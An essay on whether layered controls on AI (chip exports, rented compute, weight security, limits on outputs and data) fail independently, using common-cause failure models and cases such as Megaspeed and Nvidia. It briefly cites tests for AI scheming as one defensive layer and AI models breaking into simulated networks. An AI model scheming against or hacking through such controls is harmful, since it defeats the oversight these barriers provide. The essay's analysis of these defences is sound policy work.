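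One of their examples is the internet's 13 root servers, which help computers find the address that belongs to a name. The system was meant to work as long as one of the 13 did. An article had praised the system's "complete diversity", citing how widely the servers were spread. Distance makes fires and floods at different sites nearly independent. If each server has its own strong password, a hacker has to do about 13 times as much work to get into all of them as to get into one. But if the servers share a software flaw, breaking into all 13 takes hardly more effort than breaking into one. And if false data planted in a single server can corrupt the rest, a hacker needs to break into only one, and the other 12 give him more places to try.

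Whether barriers are independent depends on the threat. The same 13 machines multiply protection against floods but give someone planting false data a choice of open routes.

### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in large organisations, compared layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes are the weaknesses in each layer, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "Swiss cheese-style" defence for AI models that companies use internally. Its layers include tests for scheming, limits on which staff may use a model, oversight bodies, and emergency plans drawn up with governments.

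The Swiss cheese model shows why several imperfect barriers can be better than one good one, but not how often their holes line up. If someone punched holes in each slice at random, the chance of a clear path through all the slices would be the product of the chances for each slice. If they stacked the slices and drilled through them all, the holes would line up however many slices there were. Inspecting the slices one at a time would not show which they had done.

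The Swiss cheese picture also assumes that every threat has to pass through the slices, so it leaves out routes around them. The slices may not all be in the way of the same threat, either. Stix and colleagues want each layer to address specific threats, which is sensible, but a threat that only one layer addresses will get through if that layer fails.

### The beta-factor model

When one cause defeats several safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines such events as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". An aircraft with three copies of a critical system once crashed because a single vibration affected all three.

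The nuclear industry has led the work on these failures, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. A reactor may have several emergency pumps, but they are of little use if one flood can stop them all. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. The software company PTC explains in *Beta Factor Model* that the model assumes a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group.

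Let p be the chance that a single barrier fails, b the share of its failures that have the common cause, and n the number of barriers. Then

chance that all n fail ≈ b·p + ((1 − b)·p)ⁿ.

The b·p is the chance that the common cause strikes. The rest is the chance that all the barriers fail separately at the same time. With p = 0.1 and b = 0.1, the results are:

| Barriers | If independent | With a common cause |
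|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.010 |

A second barrier still cuts the chance of failure by more than four-fifths. Barriers beyond the third add almost no protection, because the chance of failure can't fall below b·p, which is 0.01. Making the common cause half as frequent would lower the chance of failure with three barriers to about 0.006, and no number of extra barriers of the same kind could lower it that far.

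A barrier that the common cause doesn't affect, however, adds its full protection. If a defender with three barriers adds a fourth that also fails one time in ten, but for unrelated reasons, the chance that all of them fail drops tenfold, to about 0.001.

The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables either every barrier or none, while real causes often defeat only some, such as two out of five. It is also hard to estimate b. Reactor operators can use records of pumps and valves that failed together, but nobody has comparable records for controls on AI, so the 0.1 here is only an illustration.

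### Differences in difficulty

Barriers can also fail together without any single event that knocks them all out. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this with two coins. Under one set of conditions, each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails. Under another, each has a 0.6 chance. Somebody picks the conditions at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence predicts two tails with a chance of 0.25. The true chance is

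0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26.

Neither coin influences the other, but a tail on one is some evidence that the conditions favour tails, which makes a tail on the other more likely.

Eckhardt and Lee were interested in programs that different people write to the same specification. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and programmers who never meet may well get the same ones wrong. If p is the average chance that a program fails, then for two programs picked at random

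chance that both fail = p² + the variance of the difficulty.

The variance measures how much the chance of failure differs from one input to another. For the coins it is 0.01, the gap between 0.25 and 0.26. The failures are independent only when the variance is zero, which requires practically every input to be equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

They also showed how ignoring the variance could lead designers to use too few programs. In an invented example, each program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers want a majority vote among several programs to fail less than once in a billion. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough. Because some inputs in the example are harder than others, the designers need 17.

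The same mathematics works for adversaries of uneven skill. Suppose that 90 percent of them are amateurs, who pass each barrier with a chance of 0.01, and 10 percent are professionals, such as intelligence agencies, who pass each with a chance of 0.91. The average is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1.

Suppose also that the barriers are independent for any given adversary. An adversary picked at random still passes three of them with a chance of

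0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.91³ ≈ 0.075,

which is 75 times the 0.001 that comes from multiplying the averages. Even ten barriers would let about 4 percent through. The barriers aren't independent across the whole population, because passing one says a lot about who the adversary is. Of those who get past any one barrier, 91 percent are professionals, and so somebody who has passed one has a 0.83 chance of passing the next.

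A defender who tests each of three barriers separately finds that each stops nine attempts out of ten, but 99 percent of the people it stops are amateurs. If the defender is mainly worried about a hostile state, that average is the wrong number to use. The state has a 0.91 chance of passing each barrier, so its chance of passing all three is 0.91³, or about 0.75.

Adding a fourth barrier of the same kind reduces the overall chance of an attacker getting through only from 0.075 to 0.069. Adding a barrier that everyone, including professionals, passes one time in ten reduces it to 0.0075. The two barriers have the same average failure rate, but the first leaves the overall chance more than nine times as high. It therefore matters which class of attacker a security measure is designed to stop. An AI company could add many measures against criminals and insiders and still do little to slow down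 a state.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the results vote. This is N-version programming. It was expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models write code cheaply. (Programs written by the same model presumably share more of their mistakes than programs written by strangers.)

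The best-known test of whether such programs fail independently is described in Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. After each program had passed 200 tests, they ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases.

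The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the distance between the programmers didn't prevent them. Some students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The most experienced programmer made some of the same mistakes as the others.

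Having several programs still helped a lot. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while a vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. A University of Washington lecture slide concludes that extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one, which seems too harsh for a 17-fold improvement. It is fairer to say that the students' programs multiplied reliability, but by much less than the product rule predicts.

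Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who championed N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the students who wrote the programs had worked without a disciplined process, that 200 tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much variety. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

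Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They had seen this happen with faults in unrelated parts of their own programs. They could find no published failure rates for the UCLA programs, so nobody could compare the two sets. They also argued that the UCLA programmers had less room to differ because their 64-page specification told them which algorithms to use.

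The critics could still be right that a stricter process reduces shared failures, but according to Knight and Leveson, nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. A NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities, and its team included John Kelly, one of the critics. By Knight and Leveson's account, that study also found that the programs did not fail independently.

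These experiments are about honest mistakes in small programs, so their numbers don't carry over to chip licences or customer checks. But they do refute the general idea that people who work separately will fail independently.

### Choosing barriers with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to keep safeguards from failing together. Separation isolates them, for example by giving them different power supplies, and can at best make their failures independent. Forced diversity means deliberately building them differently, even if nobody knows exactly which failures this will prevent. Tailored diversity means choosing each safeguard to be strong where the others are weak, which can make joint failure less likely than it would be if they failed independently.

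They apply this to systems that detect intruders on a computer network. For two detectors A and B,

chance that both miss an attack = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the detectors tend to miss the same attacks, zero if there is no such tendency, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

Suppose, to put numbers on it, that half of all attacks use stolen passwords and half use software flaws. Detectors A and B each miss 10 percent of the password attacks and 50 percent of the others, which is 30 percent on average. Detector C misses 60 percent of the password attacks but only 10 percent of the others, an average of 35 percent. If the detectors are independent within each type of attack, the results are:

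| Pair | Product of the averages | Actual chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9% | 13% |
| A and C | 10.5% | 5.5% |

C is the worst detector on its own but the best one to combine with A. A buyer who picked the two detectors with the best averages would get the worse pair.

Independence within each type of attack is itself an assumption, but Littlewood and Strigini give a limit that doesn't need it. For each type of attack, two detectors can't both miss more often than the better one misses. A and C together therefore miss at most 10 percent of attacks, however closely their failures are linked, and A and B together miss at most 30 percent.

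To use this method, a defender has to measure barriers separately against each kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini found that the few published tests of intrusion detectors often gave only an average, which isn't enough to choose a good pair.

### An adversary who looks for the shared cause

In the beta-factor example, the common cause had a 0.01 chance of striking. A flood that disables every pump in a reactor's basement happens by chance, but a saboteur would look for a shared weakness like that. If he has a 0.3 chance of finding one that all the barriers share, and it works when he uses it, he gets through at least 30 percent of the time, no matter how many barriers there are. An estimate of b from past accidents would not include this risk.

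An adversary can also choose the kind of attack. The 13 percent for detectors A and B assumed an even mix of stolen passwords and software flaws. An attacker who knows their weakness will use only software flaws, which get past both detectors 25 percent of the time. Against A and C, his best choice is stolen passwords, which get past both only 6 percent of the time. Tailored barriers therefore help even more against an attacker who chooses his method than against a random mix, because neither method works especially well against them.

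Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is useful for reasoning about deliberate attacks, though some security specialists conclude that it isn't. The attacker doesn't know everything about the system, and the defender doesn't know when or how the attacker will strike, so both have to deal with uncertainty. The probabilities are degrees of belief instead of frequencies from a long series of trials. Littlewood and Strigini do accept that intent changes the pattern of failures. Once somebody discovers a hole, intruders may use it intensively until the defender fixes it. A hundred break-ins through the same hole result from one discovery, so they shouldn't be treated as a hundred independent failures.

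Independence is also very hard to prove by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for programs that must almost never fail. AI controls don't have to be as reliable, but there is much less evidence about them. To check a claim that only one serious attempt in 1,000 gets past three barriers, a government would need to observe several thousand serious attempts, including the successful ones, which it is least likely to notice.

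Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways several parts could fail together and changing the design to remove them. People who run AI controls can do the same without knowing any of the probabilities, by listing what each barrier relies on and checking whether the same document, supplier or official appears more than once.

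## Shared causes of failure in the AI control regime

A list like that for the American controls on AI includes the same official more than once. Jeffrey Kessler heads BIS, which licenses chip exports, large rentals of computing power and deemed exports. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) reports that Kessler has been screening every licence application himself for fear of a wrong decision, according to one current and two former employees. If his judgement is poor, several layers are weakened at once.

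### One agency with one enforcement budget

BIS staff enforce the rules on all three, along with controls on many products that have nothing to do with AI. In the 2025 fiscal year they made 1,840 checks abroad on who was using American goods and for what, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Officers at embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of them. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* puts the number of these officers at 25. If there were as many in 2025, each made about

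1,840 × 0.88 ÷ 25 ≈ 65

checks that year. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before the goods shipped.

Kessler told a House committee in July that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The administration has asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. BIS wants 290 more special agents and more than 40 extra officers abroad.

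Until the money arrives, each new layer has to be enforced by the same staff as the old ones. Suppose BIS can investigate 100 cases a year and gets 200 good leads about smuggled chips, so it can follow up half of them. If a rule on rented compute brings in another 200 leads, BIS can follow up only a quarter of each kind, which halves the chance that it investigates a given smuggler.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia, shows how slow the agency can be. American officials suspect the company of passing Nvidia chips on to China, which the company denies. According to the government timeline in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site in June 2025. It did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until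 23 November 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted the listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen". Because Megaspeed buys chips to rent them out, the delay affected two layers.

In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, four anonymous people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm make a more serious allegation, that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips virtually stopped last year. One of them says that 50 or 60 investigations were affected and that the halt followed repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called any claim that he interfered "completely false". BIS can also point to 65 criminal convictions in the 2025 fiscal year, and to penalties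 that rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But those figures cover every kind of export, so they don't show what happened to the Nvidia cases.

The same people told CBS News that frustrated investigators took their leads to the FBI, and that the Super Micro case began this way. If so, the case survived because a second agency could pursue it. The FBI is only a partial backup, because it can't refuse an export licence or put a company on the Entity List.

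### Bargaining with Beijing

A company on the Entity List can't buy American technology without a licence, but an unlisted, separately registered subsidiary has usually been able to. In September 2025 BIS tried to change this with its affiliates rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the listed companies' stakes are added together, so the rule would cover a distributor in Malaysia if one listed company owned 30 percent of it and another owned 20 percent.

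BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, only weeks after it took effect, following a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea on 30 October. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) recounts that China, in return, suspended its restrictions on exporting rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. The two governments later extended their truce to 10 January 2027, and BIS extended the suspension to the same day. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason of its own.

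The suspension does limited damage to the controls on advanced chips, because those already apply to any firm whose ultimate parent is in China. It matters more for weaker chips and other technology, which a listed company's subsidiary may still be able to buy.

But the deal also shows that Washington will trade a control for something unrelated to AI, and the affiliates rule isn't the only control that could be traded. American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in July, and Beijing says that the November rule on rented compute violates understandings with Washington. The truce runs out on 10 January, and the November rule's deadlines for comments and licences follow within six weeks. A single agreement early in the new year could therefore weaken the affiliates rule, the chip licences and the rule on rented compute.

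The Treasury Department wrote the November rule with the National Security Council, and the Treasury secretary also announced the extension of the truce. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Having other departments write the rule may have avoided delays inside BIS, but it also meant that officials who bargain with China helped decide the technical details of a control.

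Political pressure can also tighten several layers at once. In November, after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, the government restricted rentals, required licences for chips going to five more countries and blacklisted Megaspeed within about a week.

Frequent changes of direction make BIS's other problems worse. Kate Koren, who left the agency in January, told NPR that its leaders are unsure which way policy is going, which leads to delays. A survey by the US-China Business Council in August found that nearly all of the 31 American firms it asked about sales to China faced delays getting licences. The council represents exporters, so it has an interest in complaining, but some of its members have waited over a year, and BIS's own policy is to take no more than 90 days.

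### Knowing who the customer is

Chip sellers, data centres and AI developers all have to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. A front company that fools one of them can show the same papers to the others.

Even a legal sale to China depends on such checks. Tang and Tran explain that a licence to sell H200s there requires the exporter to say who will use the chips remotely, and that shell companies can hide the real users. The size limit on rentals also depends on knowing who the customer is. If a customer can split a job across ten clusters under different names, a regulator might need to set the limit ten times lower to catch the job.

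Megaspeed's ownership shows how hard it can be to tell who controls a company. An Associated Press report, reposted by Head Topics as *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), traces the company to 2015, when it began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 all its shares went to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who became a Megaspeed executive. By November 2023 she was no longer listed as a director, and her shares had gone to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman. Yet Singapore's government says she was chief executive and one of the "key controllers" when it opened an investigation in February 2025. It suspected that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role, but found too little evidence of a crime. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

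A seller who checked only the share register in 2024 would have found a Singaporean owner. The affiliates rule might not help in such a case, because it is based on share ownership and doesn't automatically cover a company that a listed party controls by other means.

Access to models has the same weakness. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Washington think tank treats these sales and distillation as one problem of knowing who is buying and whether to trust them. That description fits the fake accounts that distillers use. But OpenAI and Google say they allow some Chinese-owned customers in certain places, and the law doesn't forbid these sales. Better identity checks would catch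 the fake accounts but wouldn't stop a sale to a customer the seller has already identified and accepted.

The Atlantic Council's main evidence comes from its research on companies that sell spyware. When one country restricted them, they set up subsidiaries in another. QuaDream, an Israeli firm, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls cut off its access to them. The think tank therefore wants governments to track the people behind these companies as well as the company names. With Megaspeed, that would have meant continuing to track Alice Huang after her shares changed hands.

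### The same transit countries

Smugglers and renters both depend heavily on Malaysia and Singapore, and Singapore is also where the three Chinese subsidiaries got their AI services.

American officials need the host government's help to trace smuggled chips and to see who is using the chips that stay in the country. They inspected a Megaspeed site with the Singaporean authorities in June 2025. Malaysia's trade ministry is now working with customs officers to find out what happened to chips imported by Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. If either government stopped cooperating, both tasks would become harder.

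On the other hand, Washington has only a few governments to persuade. Malaysia's export permits for AI chips made smuggling through the country harder, and a similar deal could cover checks on renters. But smugglers and renters could both move to another country with spare electricity and weak customs enforcement.

### One dominant supplier

Nvidia makes most of the chips that Chinese companies want to buy, smuggle or rent, so its own checks matter for all three routes. Its records also help the government find out where the chips went. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before the government's Entity List decision. But Megaspeed bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to records cited by CBS News.

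Future checks may rely even more on Nvidia. Tang and Tran describe Nvidia software that can show which country a chip is in. This would help against smuggling and might also let a regulator see where rented chips are. So far the software seems to work only on the Blackwell generation.

This reliance on one company explains why the allegations about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, caused such alarm. In October The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had found that he was close to Alice Huang and that she was passing information to Beijing. The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* summarises the reporting and notes that the two are not related. Beijing denies that she was a spy. American officials disagreed about the evidence, according to a CNN report cited by MeriTalk. On 12 November the attorney general said that the Justice Department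 had not reached a conclusion.

Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, and the board brought him back on 23 November after Trump intervened on his behalf. *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026) reports that the board said it had heard from senior American officials and was confident his return posed no risk to national security. *Nvidia Board Unanimously Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Trump said the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Huang told House lawmakers that he knew of no export violations. An independent investigation into whether a foreign intelligence service targeted him continues.

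None of this shows that anybody influenced Nvidia's sales, but the weakness exists whether or not the allegations are true. A foreign service that wants more chips to reach China can concentrate on one company and, if it succeeded, could affect both direct exports and sales to cloud operators. Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* reports that Nvidia has set up a board committee on national security and export controls and is hiring a chief compliance officer. These changes may well make Nvidia more careful, but they are still checks inside the same company.

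### Insiders and cloud administrators

Some people have inside access to systems that several different controls protect. A large cloud company may store a developer's weights, sell access to its models, rent out chips and screen the customers for all these services. An administrator with broad enough permissions might be able to copy the weights, delete the records that would reveal distillation and hide who is using a cluster. No public case involves one person doing all three.

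The closest example of a shared cause is Linwei Ding's case, since one engineer's access at Google was enough to copy secrets about both its chips and its supercomputer software. If the allegations are true, the Super Micro defendants also got past two barriers, the export rules and the later inspection.

A company can separate these powers so that nobody who can read the weights can also change the logs. This makes joint failure less likely, but two dishonest employees could still help each other, and a small company may not have enough staff to divide the work.

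### AI systems skilled at cyber attack

AI systems that are good at hacking threaten every barrier that depends on computer security. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests this year, the newest models broke into a simulated company network that an older model had failed to breach, though no human defenders were protecting it.

If AI does make attackers better, the improvement multiplies too. Suppose a hacker has to pass three digital barriers, each with a chance of 0.1, and a new model raises each chance to 0.3. His chance of passing all three goes from

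0.1³ = 0.001 to 0.3³ = 0.027.

Each of the three barriers has become three times easier to pass, so passing all three has become 27 times easier. A barrier that doesn't depend on software, such as a shortage of chips, would be as strong as before.

A failure in one layer can also cause a failure in another. The researchers who broke into OpenAI's systems this year used a model from Anthropic, and a thief with access to a strong model could use it to try to steal another developer's weights. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Which side gains more may depend on how quickly companies fix the flaws they find.

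### Which layers come closest to independence

The table shows how strongly each shared cause could affect each layer. "Strong" means a failure there could open most of the layer, "some" means it would weaken the layer, and a dash means little or no connection. Dutch controls on lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, have their own row. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, and the Dutch government decides which of them ASML may export.

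| Layer | BIS capacity | US–China bargaining | Customer checks | Transit countries | Nvidia | Insiders | AI hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong | some | – |
| Remote access | strong | strong | strong | strong | some | some | some |
| Dutch lithography controls | – | some | some | – | – | – | – |
| Weights | – | – | – | – | – | strong | strong |
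| Outputs | some | some | strong | some | – | some | some |
| Data | – | – | some | – | – | some | some |
| People | some | some | some | – | – | strong | some |

These entries are judgements, because there are no known measurements of how often AI controls fail together. Without such measurements, nobody can put a reliable number on the shared part of the beta-factor model. The cases above show that the links exist, but they came to light because something had gone wrong. Nobody knows how many front companies got past one check but were stopped by another. A government could start to measure this by recording which chip sellers, data centres and developers each known front company had fooled.

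Dutch lithography controls and a developer's own security come closest to being independent. The Dutch controls depend on officials in The Hague and a machine that is very hard to hide, while the developer's security depends on passwords, staff and software in California. American controls on chip-making equipment and on chips are less independent of each other, because BIS enforces both. BIS recently reached a $252 million settlement with the American toolmaker Applied Materials over alleged illegal shipments through another country. The Dutch controls are also subject to politics, since the Netherlands tightened them partly under American pressure, and Washington could presumably press it to loosen them.

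Even so, the Dutch pair multiplies protection only against a thief who wants to run stolen weights on Chinese-made chips. Lithography controls limit the chips that China can make, but they don't affect a thief who smuggles or rents foreign ones. A more useful pair is compute controls as a whole and the security of weights, because anyone who wants to serve a stolen model to millions of people has to get past both. Insiders are the only weakness that chip export controls and weight security share, and they are mostly different people, such as a server salesman who diverts chips and a system administrator who steals weights.

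A lab that trains a rival model on Claude's answers has to get past both compute controls and limits on outputs. But both depend heavily on customer checks, and a Chinese company with a convincing subsidiary in Singapore could use that subsidiary to rent chips and to open an account. A developer can make the two controls more independent by monitoring what accounts do as well as who owns them, since a lab that asks a million carefully graded programming questions looks suspicious under any name.

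Chip exports and remote access are nearly one layer. They share four strong entries, and since November they have also shared a rule. They are alternative ways of getting compute, though, so their barriers never multiplied in the first place, and the effect of the shared causes depends on how much compute the adversary needs. Suppose each barrier has a 0.1 chance of failing:

| | At least one route open | Both routes open |
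|---|---|---|
| Barriers fail independently | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Barriers always fail together | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the barriers tend to fail together rather than independently, a group that needs only one server is less likely to find a way in. But a company that needs both smuggled and rented chips to train a frontier model is ten times as likely to get them.

The table leaves out the adversary's skill, a cause of failure shared by every pair of controls. An intelligence service that can break into a developer's network can probably also set up a good front company. Lithography controls and weight security may fail almost independently against a criminal group, but only weight security is likely to matter to such a group. Both can matter against a state, and multiplying their average failure rates would then understate the chance that both fail.

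## Delay and added cost versus complete denial

A Chinese lab that rents chips through a front company may eventually get what it needs, but a year late and at twice the usual price. Whether the controls failed depends on whether the government wanted to deny access completely or only to delay it and make it more expensive.

Complete denial means the adversary never gets the capability. Delay means he gets it later than he would have without the controls. Cost imposition means he needs more money or staff to get it, or faces more political trouble. Denial has failed once the lab has trained its model, but the lab has still lost a year, during which American models have improved, and paid twice as much.

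American officials have mostly described the goal as staying ahead. In September 2022, shortly before the first chip rules, then national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Chatham House also describes the aim as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time.

Analysts who defend the controls set a similar standard. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief, a national security magazine, that no export controls are leakproof and that the goal should be "making evasion costly, risky, and limited in scale". James Sanders of CNAS said in the same article that the chip controls work despite today's smuggling because they impose "a large differential cost" on China. The word "differential" matters because the controls also cost the United States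 something. BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'* reports that Nvidia may once have had about 70 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips and now has practically none.

For a lab with a fixed budget, extra cost turns into delay. According to the Asia Society reply to critics of the controls, China's main chipmaker pays 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC to make comparable advanced chips. If a lab had to pay 50 percent more for its compute, it could afford only two-thirds as much. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, that would set it back

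12 × ln 1.5 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 3 months.

If the Chinese government made up the difference, the lab would lose no time and the controls would only have cost Beijing money.

### The arithmetic of delay

Delays combine like times in an attack tree. Delays from successive steps add up, and when steps run in parallel, only the slowest counts. An adversary in a hurry takes the quickest route available.

Suppose a lab needs four months to get chips and three to collect data, and can do both at once. The main training run then takes five months, and a final round of training on another model's answers takes two. Without controls, the lab finishes in 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 months. The table shows the effect of adding some controls and then a leak.

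| Situation | Chips and data | Main training | Final training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 4 (chips 4, data 3) | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Chips take 6 months longer, data 4 | 10 (chips 10, data 7) | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| Answers also take 3 months longer to collect | 10 (chips 10, data 7) | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The lab finds chips to rent in 5 months | 7 (chips 5, data 7) | 5 | 5 | 17 |

In the second row, the control on data adds no delay, because the lab is still waiting for chips when the data is ready. The limit on answers adds its full three months because that step comes later. Renting gets the lab its chips five months sooner but saves only three months overall, because the lab now has to wait for the data. This leak removes a third of the delay and leaves the lab six months behind where it would have been without controls. If the goal was to keep the lab from ever training the model,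 the leak may have defeated the controls completely.

Something similar may be happening to Chinese labs now. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says defences against distillation will probably take effect first, because they interfere with the later stages of training that labs use to update existing models. Limits on rented compute affect the large first stage, which a new flagship model needs. Both controls could therefore delay a model that needs both stages.

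Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites an anonymous source who says anti-distillation safeguards contributed to the model's delay and the rule on rented compute could push its release into early 2027 or beyond. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built from an existing model a quarter of the size. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like a much larger model. If so, Zhipu's customers have lost less time than the delay to GLM-5.5 suggests.

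Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to another of Reuters' sources. Suppose each new model is four months behind the frontier when it comes out. With a release every six months, Moonshot's lag grows from four months to ten before the next model arrives, an average of seven. With a release every 12 months, it grows from four to 16, an average of ten. Doubling the interval adds three months to the average lag, or more if the new models are also weaker. But losing all overseas compute is the worst case for Moonshot, which is trying to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

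### How far behind Chinese and open models are

Analysts measure a new model's lag by finding when the leading models first did as well. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of three months and a newer one, from October, of six to seven months for hacking skills alone. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from July, gives four to seven months for those skills. CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests AI models for the US government, compared a Chinese model with the frontier more broadly and found a lag of eight months.

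| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, overall | 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |

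The two hacking estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October. AISI's earlier tests had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, which suggests that it had narrowed by the summer.

Analysts also disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is widening. CAISI says it is. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly constant gap, and suspects CAISI of a political agenda. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence said that Chinese models trailed by only 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). On the test behind that figure, DeepSeek scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model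 scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American one 65, a gap of 28 percent.

Percentages like these are a poor guide to the lag in time, because a few points can represent many months of progress when the best models are close to the top of a test's scale. Public tests may also make trailing models look closer to the best ones than they are. *how far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

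The result also depends on which skill is tested. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at one kind of web programming in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that its release had reset the race overnight. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the same model on 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

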